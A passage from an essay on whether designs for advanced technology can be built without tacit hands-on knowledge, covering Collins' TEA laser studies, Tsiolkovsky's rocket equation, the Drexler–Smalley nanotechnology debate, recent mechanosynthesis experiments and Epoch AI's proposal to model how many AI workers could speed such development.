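Even with the right parts, builders may lack skills that nobody has written down. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) studied how seven British laboratories tried to build the TEA laser, a new carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

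Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Even then, many first attempts failed. Another British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

Secrecy was partly to blame. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A helpful AI mind would have no such reason to hold back. But the people with working lasers often didn't know what made them work. One laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everybody had thought unimportant. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very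 precisely. A second laboratory found this impossible, but a third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked. One builder had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

The same thing can happen with measurements. Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, roughly how long a crystal keeps ringing after a tap, about 20 years before anyone in the West could repeat the result, in 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to unwritten knowledge.

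A simulated laboratory would have some advantages here. The software has to store a number for every property it includes, so the mind could vary the transformer and discover that it matters. The mind also wouldn't have to put every skill into words, because operators can copy a trained neural network into a real robot, as OpenAI did with its cube-solving hand. And it could answer the builders' questions as they worked.

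But it could not warn them about a property the simulation left out. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins added that nobody had built a working laser with help only from a middleman who had not built one himself. An AI mind that had worked only in simulation would be in the same position as the middleman until somebody built the first real device.

### Designs for machines that nobody can make

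People have already tried designing machines far beyond their own tools, which is the closest human equivalent of a closed run. K. Eric Drexler, who wrote *Engines of Creation*, calls this exploratory engineering. The engineer asks whether known physics allows a machine to work, without claiming that anyone can build it yet or predicting when they will.

Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that rockets could reach space. His equation for a rocket's final speed is

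v = u · ln(M/m)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, M is the rocket's mass with fuel and m is its mass without. To escape the Earth's gravity, a rocket needs about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of around 4.4, so the fuelled rocket must be

e^(11.2/4.4) ≈ 13

times as heavy as the empty one, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. That is difficult but possible. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly 1, and the ratio becomes about 73,000, which is hopeless. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI also mentions Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years early, but admits that it picked successful examples.

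### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) is a much more ambitious example. It describes factories small enough to fit on a desk that would build large objects by pressing reactive molecules together at precise positions. Computers would control the work, and tiny conveyors would carry the parts. Drexler argued that moving parts a million times smaller could repeat their motions a million times as often.

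The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought such machines were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces his exchange of letters with Drexler. Smalley had argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but the fingers would be too fat to fit and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that his machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes work without fingers, as do ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins.

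Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that nothing working in water can make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes, because holding molecules in the right position would replace the water and random motion that ordinary chemistry relies on. Smalley still expected that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

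The main dispute was over how long that list was, and letters could not settle it. The New Atlantis (2004) said that nobody had made a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology that held up. That was some evidence in its favour, but a design can survive years of criticism without anybody knowing whether it works.

Experiments have since begun to test it. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface, but the tip's exact shape is uncertain. The company CBN Nano Technologies reverses the arrangement by moving a flat piece of silicon over specially designed molecules, which serve as both tips and tools. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter sympathetic to Drexler, reports that one tool removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. Another removed silicon atoms in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77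 kelvin.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Megan Cowie and colleagues placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface and joined two pairs into a structure four atoms long. Biostasis reported a success rate above 90% for placing the pairs. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) noted that the study had not yet been formally published and that the apparatus is not a molecular assembler.

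These results support Drexler's claim that a machine can steer a reaction by position, without fingers or water. Smalley's list is still short, though, and all the experiments take place in a vacuum at very low temperatures. Reliability is another obstacle. If each step works 90% of the time, the chance of completing 100 in a row is about one in 38,000. An even chance of completing a million would require a failure rate below 7 in ten million per step, and 100 successes out of 100 show only that the rate is probably below 3%. Correcting errors along the way would help a great deal, and the company's researchers have already found and removed a misplaced silicon atom.

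*Nanosystems* was 34 years old when Cowie and colleagues made their four-atom structure. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that little in the book was likely to be very wrong, but that we can't learn much from physics about how soon people will be able to build such things. He guessed that they had come 10 to 30% of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, his percentages imply another 63 to 243 years. A commenter replied that his estimate might be right for human researchers, but that machine intelligence could make progress much faster.

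### Epoch AI's proposal

In a July 2026 essay, Epoch AI calls for research on this possibility and suggests adding assumptions about AI to exploratory engineering. For example, researchers might assume that each AI can replace a remote worker and needs one H100, a common AI chip. They could then estimate how much sooner a large number of these AIs would develop nanotechnology if they worked at human speed, or at 100 times that speed.

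Epoch AI knows of only one public study like this. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that plentiful robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size within weeks. In an earlier study that made no such assumptions about AI, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise every galaxy it can reach.

A study can assume a billion AIs that merely match the best human experts, which is Epoch AI's reply to the objection that nobody can model a mind far more intelligent than people. If those AIs could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion more intelligent ones surely could. The same reasoning can't show that a technology is beyond more intelligent AIs, because they might succeed where the expert-level ones would fail.

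Epoch AI also argues that exploratory engineering is easier than ordinary forecasting, because it only requires finding a plausible way to build something, not predicting when people will build it. But Epoch AI's method ends with an estimate of how long development would take. Tsiolkovsky could calculate a rocket's speed from one equation, but he had no equation to predict the 41 years. Anyone studying nanotechnology this way would have to guess how many experiments would fail, so their estimated date would be much less reliable than their physics. The study could still be useful if it showed which experiments would affect the date most.

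### What could people use first?

Software would probably pass all three tests soonest. People can understand what a faster algorithm does even if they can't follow every line. A computer can check a proof that the algorithm is correct and measure its speed, and users can install it the same day. Mathematical proofs are as easy to check, but few of them lead directly to technology.

The next group would be objects that companies already make to order from a file and that are cheap to test, such as the DNA for a new fluorescent protein, a machined part or a circuit board. A new chip made by an existing process would take a few months longer. The desalinator's membrane could belong in this group if the mind designed it for ordinary plastics and existing machinery, though buyers would still want evidence that it lasts.

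New materials would usually take longer, because chemists must first find a recipe that works. A drug may be easy to manufacture, but checking it takes years of trials. Drexler's factory would probably come last, since people can read his book today but have no tools to build even a small part of the factory.
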